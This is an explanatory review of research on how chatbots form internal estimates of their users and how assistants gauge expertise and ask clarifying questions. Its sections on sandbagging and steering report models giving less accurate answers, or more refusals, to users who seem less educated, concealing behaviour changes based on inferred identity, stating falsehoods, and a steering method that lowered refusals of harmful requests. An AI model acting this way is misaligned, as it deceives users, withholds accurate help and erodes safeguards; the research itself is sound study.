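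GPT-4 then inferred the attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned label in 88 percent of cases for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues give no figure for education, because GPT-4 couldn't determine the level unless the user stated it.

To read an attribute, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They ended each conversation with the start of a reply from the chatbot, "I think the education level of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last word. In each layer these are a list x of 5,120 numbers. A probe has a list θ of 5,120 weights and calculates

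P(category) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

where θ·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the probability is high for users in the category and low for everyone else. Each category has its own probe in each layer. A probe can only weigh and add, so if it succeeds, the information must be present in a fairly accessible form.

On the 20 percent of conversations held back for testing, the best layer's probes were 98 percent accurate for age, 94 percent for gender, 96 percent for education and 97 percent for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose from early to later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

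Asking the chatbot directly worked much less well. The best way of asking about education gave the right level 60 percent of the time. When the researchers asked about gender in a user's message, the chatbot declined to guess in 88 percent of conversations. In one example, its middle layers were moving toward the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

### What the wording gives away

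If a user's words already reveal the answer, a probe can score 96 percent even when the chatbot has formed no view of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that never sees the chatbot's activations. It counts words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, and learns about language only from the training conversations. The table compares it with the published probes. The 95 percent interval shows how uncertain the classifier's accuracy is.

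| Attribute | Guessing the commonest category | Wording only (95% interval) | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 |

Every probe score lies within the interval for the classifier that sees only wording. For education, the simple classifier is nominally better.

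Garg calls the score that simple inputs can achieve the floor, the best score that the full input allows the ceiling, and the distance between them the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, the probe for gender recovers about a quarter of the headroom: (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92). For education the headroom is only 0.03, so a one-point change in either score greatly changes the result, and comparing the two scores directly makes more sense.

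Some probes pass this test. Other researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, then tried them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97 percent of the time on the new statements, while a classifier that saw only the wording was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. In that case the activations clearly held information that the surface of the text did not.

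The cues come from what the simulated users write. When Garg removed the assistant's turns, accuracy for education stayed about the same, at 0.98. Some cues seem to be quirks of the model that wrote the conversations. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, well below its scores on the mixed conversations.

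Nobody can run this check for education with the published data, because all its education conversations come from GPT-3.5. Still, there is reason to be suspicious, because GPT-4 couldn't tell a user's education from the same kind of conversation, while a program that counts letters and words could do so almost perfectly. Perhaps GPT-3.5 has a few fixed habits when it writes as someone with little schooling. A classifier could learn these habits from thousands of labelled examples, but they would be a poor guide to real people. The comparison is not quite fair, since GPT-4 had no labelled examples to learn from.

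Garg concludes only that high accuracy on these conversations can't show whether the chatbot has a user model, because the conversations were meant to reveal the attribute. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe on one set of texts by real people, giving the chatbot five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the probe was right 85 percent of the time, averaged over men and women, so it had learned more than the quirks of two chatbots. But Reddit comments can explicitly reveal their author's gender too, and they ran no equivalent test for education.

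### Changing the estimate

A probe's accuracy shows what one can predict from the activations. To find out whether the activations affect the chatbot's answers, researchers have to change them. Chen and colleagues used a common method called steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + N × v

Here v is a direction, such as the one that separates college-educated users from the rest, and N is how far to push along it. The researchers set N to 8 and made the change in ten of the model's layers for every word of the reply.

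The researchers took the directions from the weights of probes. Besides the reading probes described above, they trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on it. The chatbot answered each question twice, once pushed towards one kind of user and once towards a contrasting kind. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to the user it was meant for, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

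| Direction taken from | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

The control probes steered the chatbot better than the reading probes, although they were slightly less accurate at classifying users (0.93 against 0.96 for education). This suggests that a probe's accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much its direction affects the model's behaviour.

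Some of the changes affected the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. In one test, a user living in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. It made this false claim instead of recommending a connecting flight as the cheaper option, which somebody on a tight budget may well prefer.

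Pushing the chatbot along the education direction could also introduce errors into its answers. When it was pushed towards "college and more" and asked to explain the central dogma of molecular biology, it correctly described how information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins. When it was pushed towards "some schooling", it compared DNA to a special book of instructions, which is a reasonable simplification. But it then said that a new cell uses the message to make a copy of itself and that this copy "is called a protein", which is wrong, and a reader with little schooling is the least likely to notice the error.

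The criticism of the probes does not undermine these results, because a classifier that counts words can identify the simulated users but gives no way to change the chatbot's answers. The interventions show that Llama-2-Chat contains directions that influence whom it writes for, and that shifting its activations along them can change the facts in its answers as well as the style.

The education direction may represent something closer to "write for a child" than to the user's education. The "some schooling" category includes primary school, and the answers in that condition used emojis and explained supply and demand through children who want toys. An adult who left school at 14 would presumably find this odd. GPT-4 would have matched the answers to the users just as easily if the direction meant "write for a child". Steering also forces the activations to move, so it doesn't show how far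 they move along the same direction when a real person types a question.

### Nineteen people with a dashboard

Chen and colleagues built the probes and the steering into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that displays the current estimate of the user and lets the user change it. Nineteen people used it to ask for advice about a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average.

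That figure is weak evidence of the probes' accuracy, because a panel that always displayed "adult, college, female" would have been right about 86 percent of the time, assuming the two participants over 35 were under 65. All 19 participants were adults with a college degree, and nine had a doctorate, so the study gives no evidence that the probes can tell more educated people from less educated ones.

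One woman asked for camping ideas, and the panel classified her as a man with some schooling. Another wrote "I don't own any dresses", and the panel classified her the same way. Across all turns, the estimates were right 70 percent of the time for men and 59 percent for women, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

Even a mistaken estimate could match the chatbot's behaviour. The panel displayed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. This is modest evidence that the probes pick up something the chatbot uses in ordinary conversation, when nobody is steering it. Accuracy on labelled conversations can't provide that evidence. For an attribute that the user hasn't mentioned, a probe's accuracy about the person is separate from its accuracy about the chatbot's estimate of the person.

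Participants liked being able to correct the estimate, though five said that seeing it made them uncomfortable. Several used the controls to find out what the chatbot would tell other people. One participant noticed that answers became much shorter after changing the education level or socioeconomic status. Another wanted a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when the participant set socioeconomic status to low.

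### Reading what the model assumes

The original probes learned from the label in the prompt, which describes an invented user. Later methods try to learn from the chatbot's own estimate of the user, whether or not that estimate is correct.

Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for inspecting AI systems, published one such method in November 2025 in *Scalably extracting latent representations of users*. The method trains a second language model, called a decoder, to read the first model's activations and answer questions about them in words. Researchers can ask the decoder any question, so they are not limited to categories chosen in advance, as they are with a probe.

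For training, the Transluce researchers assembled conversations in which a chatbot had assumed something about its user, such as their job or marital status. According to *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot answers several questions about each conversation, and the conversation stays in the data set only if all the answers fit the same assumption. The labels are still imperfect, but they come from the chatbot's behaviour.

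Huang and colleagues, also at Transluce, wanted decoders whose answers people could check. An encoder translates the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into concepts, passing on only 16 of a possible 32,768 for each word. The decoder receives these concepts and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful in general. The researchers trained both parts together to predict how web text continues, then trained the decoder on questions about 78 user attributes.

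They tested it on two attributes they had held back, gender and age. With enough training text, it did about as well as a decoder that could read all the activations. In one test item, a hidden instruction tells the chatbot that the user is a woman, and the user then asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, which doesn't mention gender, so a correct answer suggests that the chatbot carried the fact forward while it read the question. This makes the test harder to pass from wording alone than the one with the role-played users, although the hidden instruction still states the user's gender outright.

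Checking an answer against the concepts isn't always easy. For the woman with brain fog, the active concepts included words such as "her" and "girl", but for a man who asked about hormones, the relevant concepts were the names Jeff and Luis. Someone who saw only those names might not guess that they were about gender. The researchers held back only gender and age from training, so the results don't show how well the method would recover an assumption about education that it hadn't been trained on.

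In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, published in September 2026, Holmov, Huang and colleagues start by having a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether they have a school or university education. They ask each question in several ways and change the order of the options. They define the model's belief as the average probability it gives to each answer.

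Next, they take the activations h that the model has after reading the conversation and compress them into a list of 128 numbers, v. A second copy of the model sees only the question about the user, without the conversation, and the method writes the short list into its activations h₂:

v = A × h

h₂′ = h₂ + B × v

Training adjusts only the tables of weights A and B, until the second copy gives nearly the same answers about the user as the first. The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers. Researchers can then use the same numbers to read a belief or to change it.

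Holmov and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 13 attributes, using about 58,000 conversations. They call these conversations natural, but just over half are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They also trained ordinary probes on artificial messages in which the user states the attribute, for example "Hi! I don't have much money", and then sets an unrelated task. The table shows the probes' macro-F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and give rare categories the same weight as common ones. Guessing would score about 0.34.

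| Model | Trained and tested on stated attributes | Trained on stated attributes, tested on natural conversations | Trained and tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Probes that were nearly perfect on artificial messages did little better than guessing on natural conversations. The artificial messages are cruder than the role-played conversations behind TalkTuner, so the result doesn't directly measure how well TalkTuner's probes would work on natural conversations. But it supports the same worry, that a probe can learn to recognise how users announce an attribute without learning to recognise what the model infers when they don't.

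The 128 numbers kept most of the readable information, with scores of 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations, and were much better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing them switched the model's answer about the user to the intended one in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for steering the full activations in the usual way and 13 percent for a random change of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, at 51 against 38 percent in Qwen3 and 44 against 21 percent in OLMo-3. On average, changing one estimate in Llama also flipped its answers about the other attributes 37 percent of the time, so it would be hard to change the education estimate without affecting income or age.

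Garg's criticism still applies in part to the reading results. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random numbers, not with a classifier that sees only the wording, and a model's estimate of its user might also be predictable from the user's words. The steering results are better evidence that the model has something like a user model, because they rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would have the same effect.

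Llama-3.1-8B's user model classified the user as university-educated in 94 percent of the conversations. The users' actual education is unknown, so this may be correct for most of them. But an assistant that classifies nearly everyone this way can't use the estimate to tell which users need more explanation, and it will overestimate the education of many users without a degree.

### Worse answers for some users

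It would be reasonable for an assistant to use simpler words with someone who has had little schooling, but not to give that person less accurate information. This concern goes back at least to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite it for what they call sandbagging, in which a chatbot may give worse answers to users who seem less educated.

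Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 questions together with a short biography of the person asking. The models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native English speaker, and one model refused to answer such users more often. The questions stayed the same, so the biography must have caused the difference.

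Good teaching can't explain a loss of accuracy, because if a question has one correct answer, that answer is correct for everyone, and users who know less about the subject depend on it more. One possible cause is that a model trained to continue text also learns to match its quality, so a biography of someone with little schooling makes a mistaken answer more likely. Another is that the model introduces errors when it simplifies, as Llama-2-Chat did with the cell and the protein. The two causes would need different remedies, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

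The experiment measures how a model answers once it is given information about the user's education. Few people give a chatbot a biography, so how often the problem arises in practice depends on what the model infers without one. If other models resemble Llama-3.1-8B, they will classify most users as graduates, and many people without a degree will avoid the worse answers because of that error. The people most likely to get worse answers would be those who mention their background or whose English makes it obvious. Companies could also increase the risk by having an assistant remember personal details and add them to every conversation, since the model would then have something close to a biography instead of an uncertain inference.

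The three models are old by the standards of October 2026, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Holmov and colleagues mention a 2026 Transluce study, *User awareness in frontier models*, which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, and rarely state this in their output. As they describe it, the finding is about the user's identity in general, so it doesn't show whether less educated users still receive less accurate answers. It does suggest that developers can't find this out by reading what the models write about their users.

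A model's view of its user can determine whether it answers a request. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of harmful requests, and it refused 98 percent of them. When they changed only its estimate of the user's intentions, from hostile to harmless, it refused 62 percent. Changing its estimate of the user's gender, or making random changes of the same size, lowered refusals only to 87 percent. Intent is a different attribute from education, and there are good reasons for a model to use it, but the experiment shows how an estimate that never appears in the conversation can affect what information a user gets.

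### Is education a stand-in for knowledge?

An assistant that knows nothing else about a user may do slightly better by guessing their level of education than by assuming everyone is the same. General measures carry some information, as the single ability score per student did in the Eedi mathematics data. But that score came from the student's own answers in one subject. A level of education covers all subjects, and it describes what somebody studied, perhaps decades ago, rather than what they know now.

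For many questions, a chatbot's estimate of its user's education is a misleading guide to what the user knows. The 30 questions that Chen and colleagues used to test the education direction include one from a user trying to fix a car engine and another from someone who wants to start a vegetable garden. A mechanic who left school at 16 knows more about car engines than most people with doctorates. In the dashboard study, nine people with doctorates asked for an exercise plan, and their degrees were no indication of whether they knew how to do a deadlift.

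Even where education is relevant, a single remark about the topic can outweigh it. Suppose half of all graduates and a quarter of other people know what a network address is. If the printer's owner hasn't said anything useful yet, knowing whether they have a degree changes the estimate by 25 percentage points. Now suppose the owner writes "I've already reserved an address for it", as would 20 percent of people who understand the concept and 1 percent of those who don't in this situation. By Bayes's rule, the chance that they understand it becomes 95 percent for a graduate and 87 percent for anyone else. If they instead ask "What's a network address?", as would 1 percent of people who understand the concept and 20 percent of those who don't, the chances fall to 5 and 2 percent.

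| What the assistant has seen | Graduate | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the topic | 50% | 25% |
| "I've already reserved an address for it" | 95% | 87% |
| "What's a network address?" | 5% | 2% |

This calculation also assumes that the assistant knows for certain whether the owner has a degree. In practice it would have to infer this from the same messages, which are usually better evidence of what the owner knows about the topic than of their schooling. Estimating education first, and then knowledge from education, loses some of that evidence. The assistant can instead judge familiarity with the topic directly from the query.

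A user's education level may be more useful for deciding how to explain something than what to explain. Someone used to reading textbooks will probably cope better with a long, abstract answer, whatever facts they lack. But their education level can't show whether they have a knowledge, capability or conceptual gap.

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the assistant overestimates or underestimates the user. A user who gets an answer that is too difficult can see that they don't understand it and ask for a simpler one, though some will just thank the assistant. But when the assistant underestimates a user and leaves information out, the user can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. The traveller who is told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii books a connection, and has no reason to ask whether the chatbot would have told someone else about the direct ones.

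## Assistants judging a user's expertise and checking understanding

Education is a poor guide to what someone knows about printers, so an assistant would do better to judge the user's expertise in the topic itself. Chat logs give some idea of how well assistants' answers suit the people who ask. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, from June 2024. All were in English, had at least two exchanges and covered subjects where expertise matters, such as programming, business and biology.

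GPT-4-Turbo gave each conversation three labels, on a five-step scale from novice to expert:

- The user's expertise, judged from the user's messages alone.
- The assistant's expertise, judged from its replies alone.
- The gauged expertise, which is the level of user the replies seem to be written for, also judged from the replies alone.

About 64 percent of users were rated as novices and fewer than 7 percent as proficient or expert. The assistant was rated as proficient or expert in 77 percent of conversations. In 57 percent of conversations, its replies seemed written for someone more expert than the user, and in 4 percent for someone less expert.

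This looks like the curse of knowledge on a large scale, but the labels may exaggerate it. An accountant who types "can I file late?" shows no expertise, so GPT-4-Turbo may have labelled many people as novices just because they wrote little. The assistant's replies are usually longer, so they can show more knowledge.

### Satisfied users

Palta and colleagues then compared the labels with users' satisfaction, which a language model also estimated from the conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction fell when the user knew more than the assistant seemed to, and was negative on average once the user was one level ahead. It also fell when the replies underestimated the user. The gap between user and assistant had almost no correlation with satisfaction for simple tasks, such as recalling a fact (−0.04), but a stronger one for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something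 (−0.29).

Novices seemed content with expert answers. Users were generally less satisfied when replies were below the proficient level, whatever their own expertise. But they wrote more when the assistant's level of expertise was close to their own.

Palta and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. A wrong or evasive reply would get a low expertise label and also annoy the user, so the quality of the answers could explain part of the link. The finding about novices is also uncertain, because Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, another analysis of Copilot conversations in Bing, found that novices had low satisfaction at every level of AI expertise. The two analyses agree that experts dislike answers below their level.

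Neither measured whether users understood what they read. The printer's owner who types "ok, thanks" would probably count as satisfied. A company that relied on such scores would see little reason to simplify its assistant's answers for novices, even if many of them couldn't follow the advice.

### The same question from different people

An assistant often has to choose the level of its first answer from a single question. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue that one question is rarely enough to judge what the user knows. A doctoral student in computer science may ask about quantum computing without understanding the physics, and anyone can paste a question full of jargon from a website.

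They tested GPT-4o on exam questions from two collections, MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and ARC-MCAS, which contains school science questions. The model read each question as if a user had asked it, and placed the user at one of five levels or answered "unknown". Cao and Huang repeated this five times per question and measured how often the runs agreed, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

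If two runs agreed on 70 percent of questions and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, kappa would be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 out of 100. On this scale, GPT-4o scored 41 on MMLU-Pro and 31 on ARC-MCAS. It could therefore pitch its answer to the same question at a beginner one time and at an expert another time.

GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 28 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 83 percent of the science questions. That is the most sensible answer if the wording doesn't reveal who is asking, although Cao and Huang treat it as a failure.

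Stable judgments aren't necessarily accurate. An assistant that labelled everyone who asked about physics an expert and everyone else a novice would have a kappa of 100, however many labels were wrong. Asking GPT-4o several times and taking the majority answer raised the agreement to 85 and 75, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

### Asking before answering

Cao and Huang's alternative, called PASSING, has the assistant ask the user something before it answers. A language model carries out each step:

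1. It drafts an answer and lists the concepts someone would need to understand it.
2. It decides what to find out, using a list of 13 strategies. One is to ask how a concept differs from a similar one.
3. It decides how to ask, using a second list of eight strategies. One is to say that the topic is difficult and then ask about a single part of it.
4. It uses the reply to fill in a form with five entries: what the user knows, what kinds of information they rely on, how they organise it, how they make decisions, and how involved they feel.
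5. It asks again if entries are still empty and it hasn't reached the limit on questions. Otherwise it estimates the user's level and writes the final answer.

In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can show fainter objects. The assistant asks whether they know how light-gathering power differs from magnification, and the user says they always thought a bigger aperture was mainly about zooming in. The assistant then asks how they would collect more rainwater and how that might relate to a telescope. The user suggests that a wider opening catches more rain, so perhaps a bigger telescope catches more light. PASSING classifies the user as an "advanced beginner", the second of the five levels, and explains that doubling the aperture's width roughly quadruples the light it collects.

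The two replies are more informative than the level because they show that the user confuses brightness with magnification and that an everyday comparison helps them reason about it. But the final answer doesn't mention magnification, so the user may still believe that large telescopes mainly zoom in. The form also records that the user feels "detached", but a hesitant sentence about rain is weak evidence for that.

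The next table compares PASSING with judging the user from the question alone. The users were simulated, and agreement is measured by kappa, on a scale out of 100.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, question alone | Agreement, question alone | Accuracy, PASSING | Agreement, PASSING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 16% | 41 | 77% | 65 |
| GPT-4o, ARC-MCAS | 20% | 31 | 87% | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 20% | 58 | 77% | 51 |
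| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ARC-MCAS | 22% | 57 | 79% | 52 |

Cao and Huang report an average of 1.2 questions to the user and a nearly threefold gain in accuracy, though the gain in the table is closer to fourfold. DeepSeek's judgments became far more accurate but slightly less stable, which shows that accuracy and stability are largely independent.

Accuracy without questions was low because Cao and Huang spread the five levels evenly over the exam questions, so any method given only the exam question should have been right about 20 percent of the time. The comparison shows that users' replies contain useful information, not that PASSING interprets a question better than other methods. Cao and Huang also write that they developed the strategies on 70 MMLU-Pro questions and tested them on 50 others, but their detailed results for this collection cover 70 conversations, so it is unclear whether the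 two sets were separate.

### Who answered the questions

PASSING's strategies came from practice on users simulated by GPT-4o Mini at each level of expertise. After every round, a language model identified which questions had been revealing and turned them into general advice. Each simulated user knew all the concepts up to their level and none above it. Real people's knowledge is patchier, and the exam studies found that language models playing novices tend to show more knowledge than real novices have.

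Cao and Huang had people play users at different levels of expertise, rather than recruiting real novices. Ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence each held 50 conversations, ten at each level. They worked from a list of concepts they were supposed to know and a description of how someone at that level thinks. PASSING identified the assigned level in 56 to 77 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the questions.

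The students' descriptions used the same five aspects as PASSING's form, so the system was partly recovering a script that matched its own categories. The students also had to imagine not knowing things they knew, which the curse of knowledge makes difficult. A real beginner may give a confident wrong answer or not understand the question.

The system had most trouble with experts. In the simulated MMLU-Pro conversations, GPT-4o recognised only one of 14 experts, rating seven as proficient and six lower still. Nearly all its estimates for other users were right. If Copilot's users are typical, the error PASSING is most likely to make, underestimating experts, is the kind that annoys people.

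The students rated PASSING's final answers as easier to understand than those of a method that judges users from their earlier conversations (about 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4). But they were rating them on behalf of the users they were playing. They also had no problem of their own to solve, so the study can't show how much the extra questions would bother someone who did.

### How rarely assistants check

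Questions like PASSING's are grounding acts, moves that build or check common ground. Most assistants make few of them unprompted. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured this using 300 conversations between people, in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 read the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message.

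The researchers counted three grounding acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human messages to contain a grounding act. When a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility.

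Training seems to be part of the cause. Shaikh and colleagues found that teaching a model to follow instructions didn't improve its grounding, and that training it on people's preferences between answers made it worse. One likely reason is that people comparing two answers tend to favour the one that gets on with the task. They rarely see how the rest of the conversation would have gone, so they don't credit an early question with preventing a later misunderstanding.

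In the emotional support conversations, a prompt that encouraged grounding overcorrected, raising GPT-3.5's share of messages with a follow-up question from 11 to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for human supporters. Clarifications remained rare, at about 1 percent compared with the supporters' 3 percent. It is easy to make a model ask more questions, but they also need to be the right kind and come at the right time.

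### What happens in real chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations between people and assistants, whereas GPT-3.5 was only imitating one side of conversations between people. The study used logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the conversational acts in each message.

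In the logs with AI assistants, users clarified in 6 percent of their turns and assistants in 2 percent. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants did. The gap in clarification reflects less badly on AI assistants given that people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns. But those people seem to have needed to clarify less, since their users corrected a misunderstanding in 3 percent of turns, compared with 18 percent for users of AI assistants.

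The human assistants also worked on a narrower range of tasks, so the collections aren't directly comparable, but the difference in follow-up questions is large. With a human assistant, users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the assistant did.

AI assistants often tried to cover every possibility instead of asking what users needed. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for people in the same role. They also often acknowledged requests with phrases such as "I understand", which may give users false confidence that the assistant has understood what they want.

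Misunderstandings in WildChat tended to recur within a conversation. The chance that a user's message signalled one was 12 percent at the start of a conversation, but 30 percent after a message that had already signalled one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding. Some of the increase may reflect difficult requests, which would cause repeated problems even if one failure did not cause the next.

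### A test of when to ask

The researchers turned these logs into a benchmark called RIFTS, which tests whether an assistant asks a question only when one is needed. They started by training Llama 3.1 8B to read a user's message and predict what the user would do next, before seeing any reply from the assistant. This is difficult, and the model's AUC was only 0.61. They then kept the messages for which its predictions were both correct and most confident, which gave 1,740 tasks of three kinds:

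- If the user went on to build on the answer, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. One such message is from a powerlifter who is unprepared for a competition a week away.
- If the user went on to clarify something or correct a misunderstanding, the assistant should ask for clarification. One of these messages is just "I need to remove a heart".
- If the user did none of these things, the assistant should answer without asking. An example is a request to convert one type of data to another in a programming language.

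The seven models scored 23 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for choosing at random. They were right on 96 percent of the tasks that called for no question and 2 percent of those that called for one, because they almost never asked one, whatever the message. The newest model was o3-mini, so the scores apply to assistants from 2025 and earlier.

Some of the answers in RIFTS are debatable. The benchmark counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but a short list of common causes would be a reasonable reply. A user who gets a story and then asks for a longer one may not have wanted a question about length beforehand, because judging a draft is easier than describing what one wants in advance. RIFTS rewards assistants for asking whenever the user would probably have had more to say, even if asking wouldn't help.

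The proposed remedy uses a similar predictor. It adds an instruction to ask for clarification when it predicts trouble, and to ask a follow-up question when it predicts that the user will build on the answer. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 percent, twice the score of the best model without it. The comparison favours the remedy, since predictors trained in the same way also selected the test questions. Still, the result shows that even a small model can ask a question when a separate predictor identifies the need for one. The researchers didn't test whether the remedy gave users better answers.

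### Questions with a mistake built in

Sometimes a user's question shows what they have misunderstood. Suppose the printer's owner writes, "Which cable do I need to reserve an address?" The question takes for granted that the job requires a cable. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Recommending a cable would confirm the mistake, but the assistant can correct it without asking anything, by saying that no cable is needed.

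Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models correct such mistakes. They took the positions of four German parties from a voting advice website and wrote 882 questions in German that presuppose the opposite of a party's real position. One question asks whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a German currency, which it doesn't. Each model answered every question three times, and human annotators sorted the answers.

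| Model | Went along with the mistake | Unclear answer | Rejected the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

The annotators also counted an answer as a rejection if the model said it didn't know the party's position, so a model could succeed without knowing anything about German politics.

Missing knowledge only partly explained the failures to reject mistaken presuppositions. The researchers also asked directly whether each party held each position, using three questions whose correct answer was yes and three whose correct answer was no. When GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the matching presupposition in all three of its answers only 53 percent of the time. When it got nearly all six wrong, it accepted the mistake in all three answers 85 percent of the time.

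Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people avoid contradicting each other to prevent embarrassment. GPT-4o answered 90 percent of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 64 percent when it was no. A general tendency to say yes, unrelated to preventing embarrassment, would produce the same pattern.

In the tests of stated beliefs, by contrast, models often insisted on correcting users who said outright that they believed something false. Those tests used different models and claims, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a model may more easily miss a belief that a user takes for granted than one they state, because the question draws attention to something else. The CDU/CSU question is about what voters discovered, and a model can answer it fluently without examining the claim about the euro.

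### When a question is worth asking

Constant checking would also make an assistant worse. Each question takes time, and a network engineer may feel patronised when asked whether they know what a network address is. Shaikh and colleagues note that a system that always checks can be irritating. In many cases the assistant can just answer, and the user can ask about anything they don't understand.

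Whether an assistant should ask what a user knows before answering depends on how likely the user is to know it. Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to a user who knows what a network address is and 0 to one who doesn't. A full explanation is worth 1 to the user who doesn't know, but only 0.8 to the one who does, because they have to read through things they already know. Asking first always leads to the right answer, but the time and annoyance reduce its value by 0.08. If p is the probability that the user knows, the average values are p for the short answer, 1 − 0.2p for the full explanation, and 0.92 for asking. Asking is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.4 and 0.92.

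| Chance that the user knows | Short answer | Full explanation | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With these values, asking is best when the chance is between 40 and 92 percent. Outside that range, the assistant is sure enough to answer without asking. If the engineer could skip the explanation almost effortlessly, so that it was worth 0.95 to them, asking would never be best. This may be why assistants give long answers so often. But the calculation treats length as harmless to the novice, who may not find the one sentence they need in a page of advice.

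Asking is also less useful if the answer is unreliable. Someone who says "ok, thanks" to be polite may also say yes when asked whether they know what a network address is. PASSING's question about magnification is more reliable because the user has to show what they understand, much as a student does in a tutoring program, but it also feels more like an exam.

Relying on users to ask questions works best when they know what they are missing. In *Touching or Chatting* (2026), He, McCracken and colleagues had 12 blind or low-vision people learn two unfamiliar chart types with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. Participants said they needed some idea of how a chart works before they could ask useful questions about it. They rated the assistant 4.75 out of 5 for exploring data in a chart type they had just learned, but 4.00 for learning the chart type itself.

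Each participant also handled a raised model of one of the two types of chart. They felt that this prepared them to ask better questions, but they did no better on questions about how a chart works when they had learned it with a model. The evidence is therefore about what a small group found helpful, though it does fit the problem with conceptual gaps. The printer's owner can easily ask where the router's password is, but someone who has never heard of network addresses can't know that this is the idea they lack.

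An assistant can make checking less of a burden by asking a question that also moves the task forward. For example, it can ask the printer's owner to open the router's settings and describe what they see, rather than asking whether they understand network addresses. The reply "two devices with the same number" shows that the user is ready for the next step, while "it wants a password" shows which fact the assistant needs to supply.

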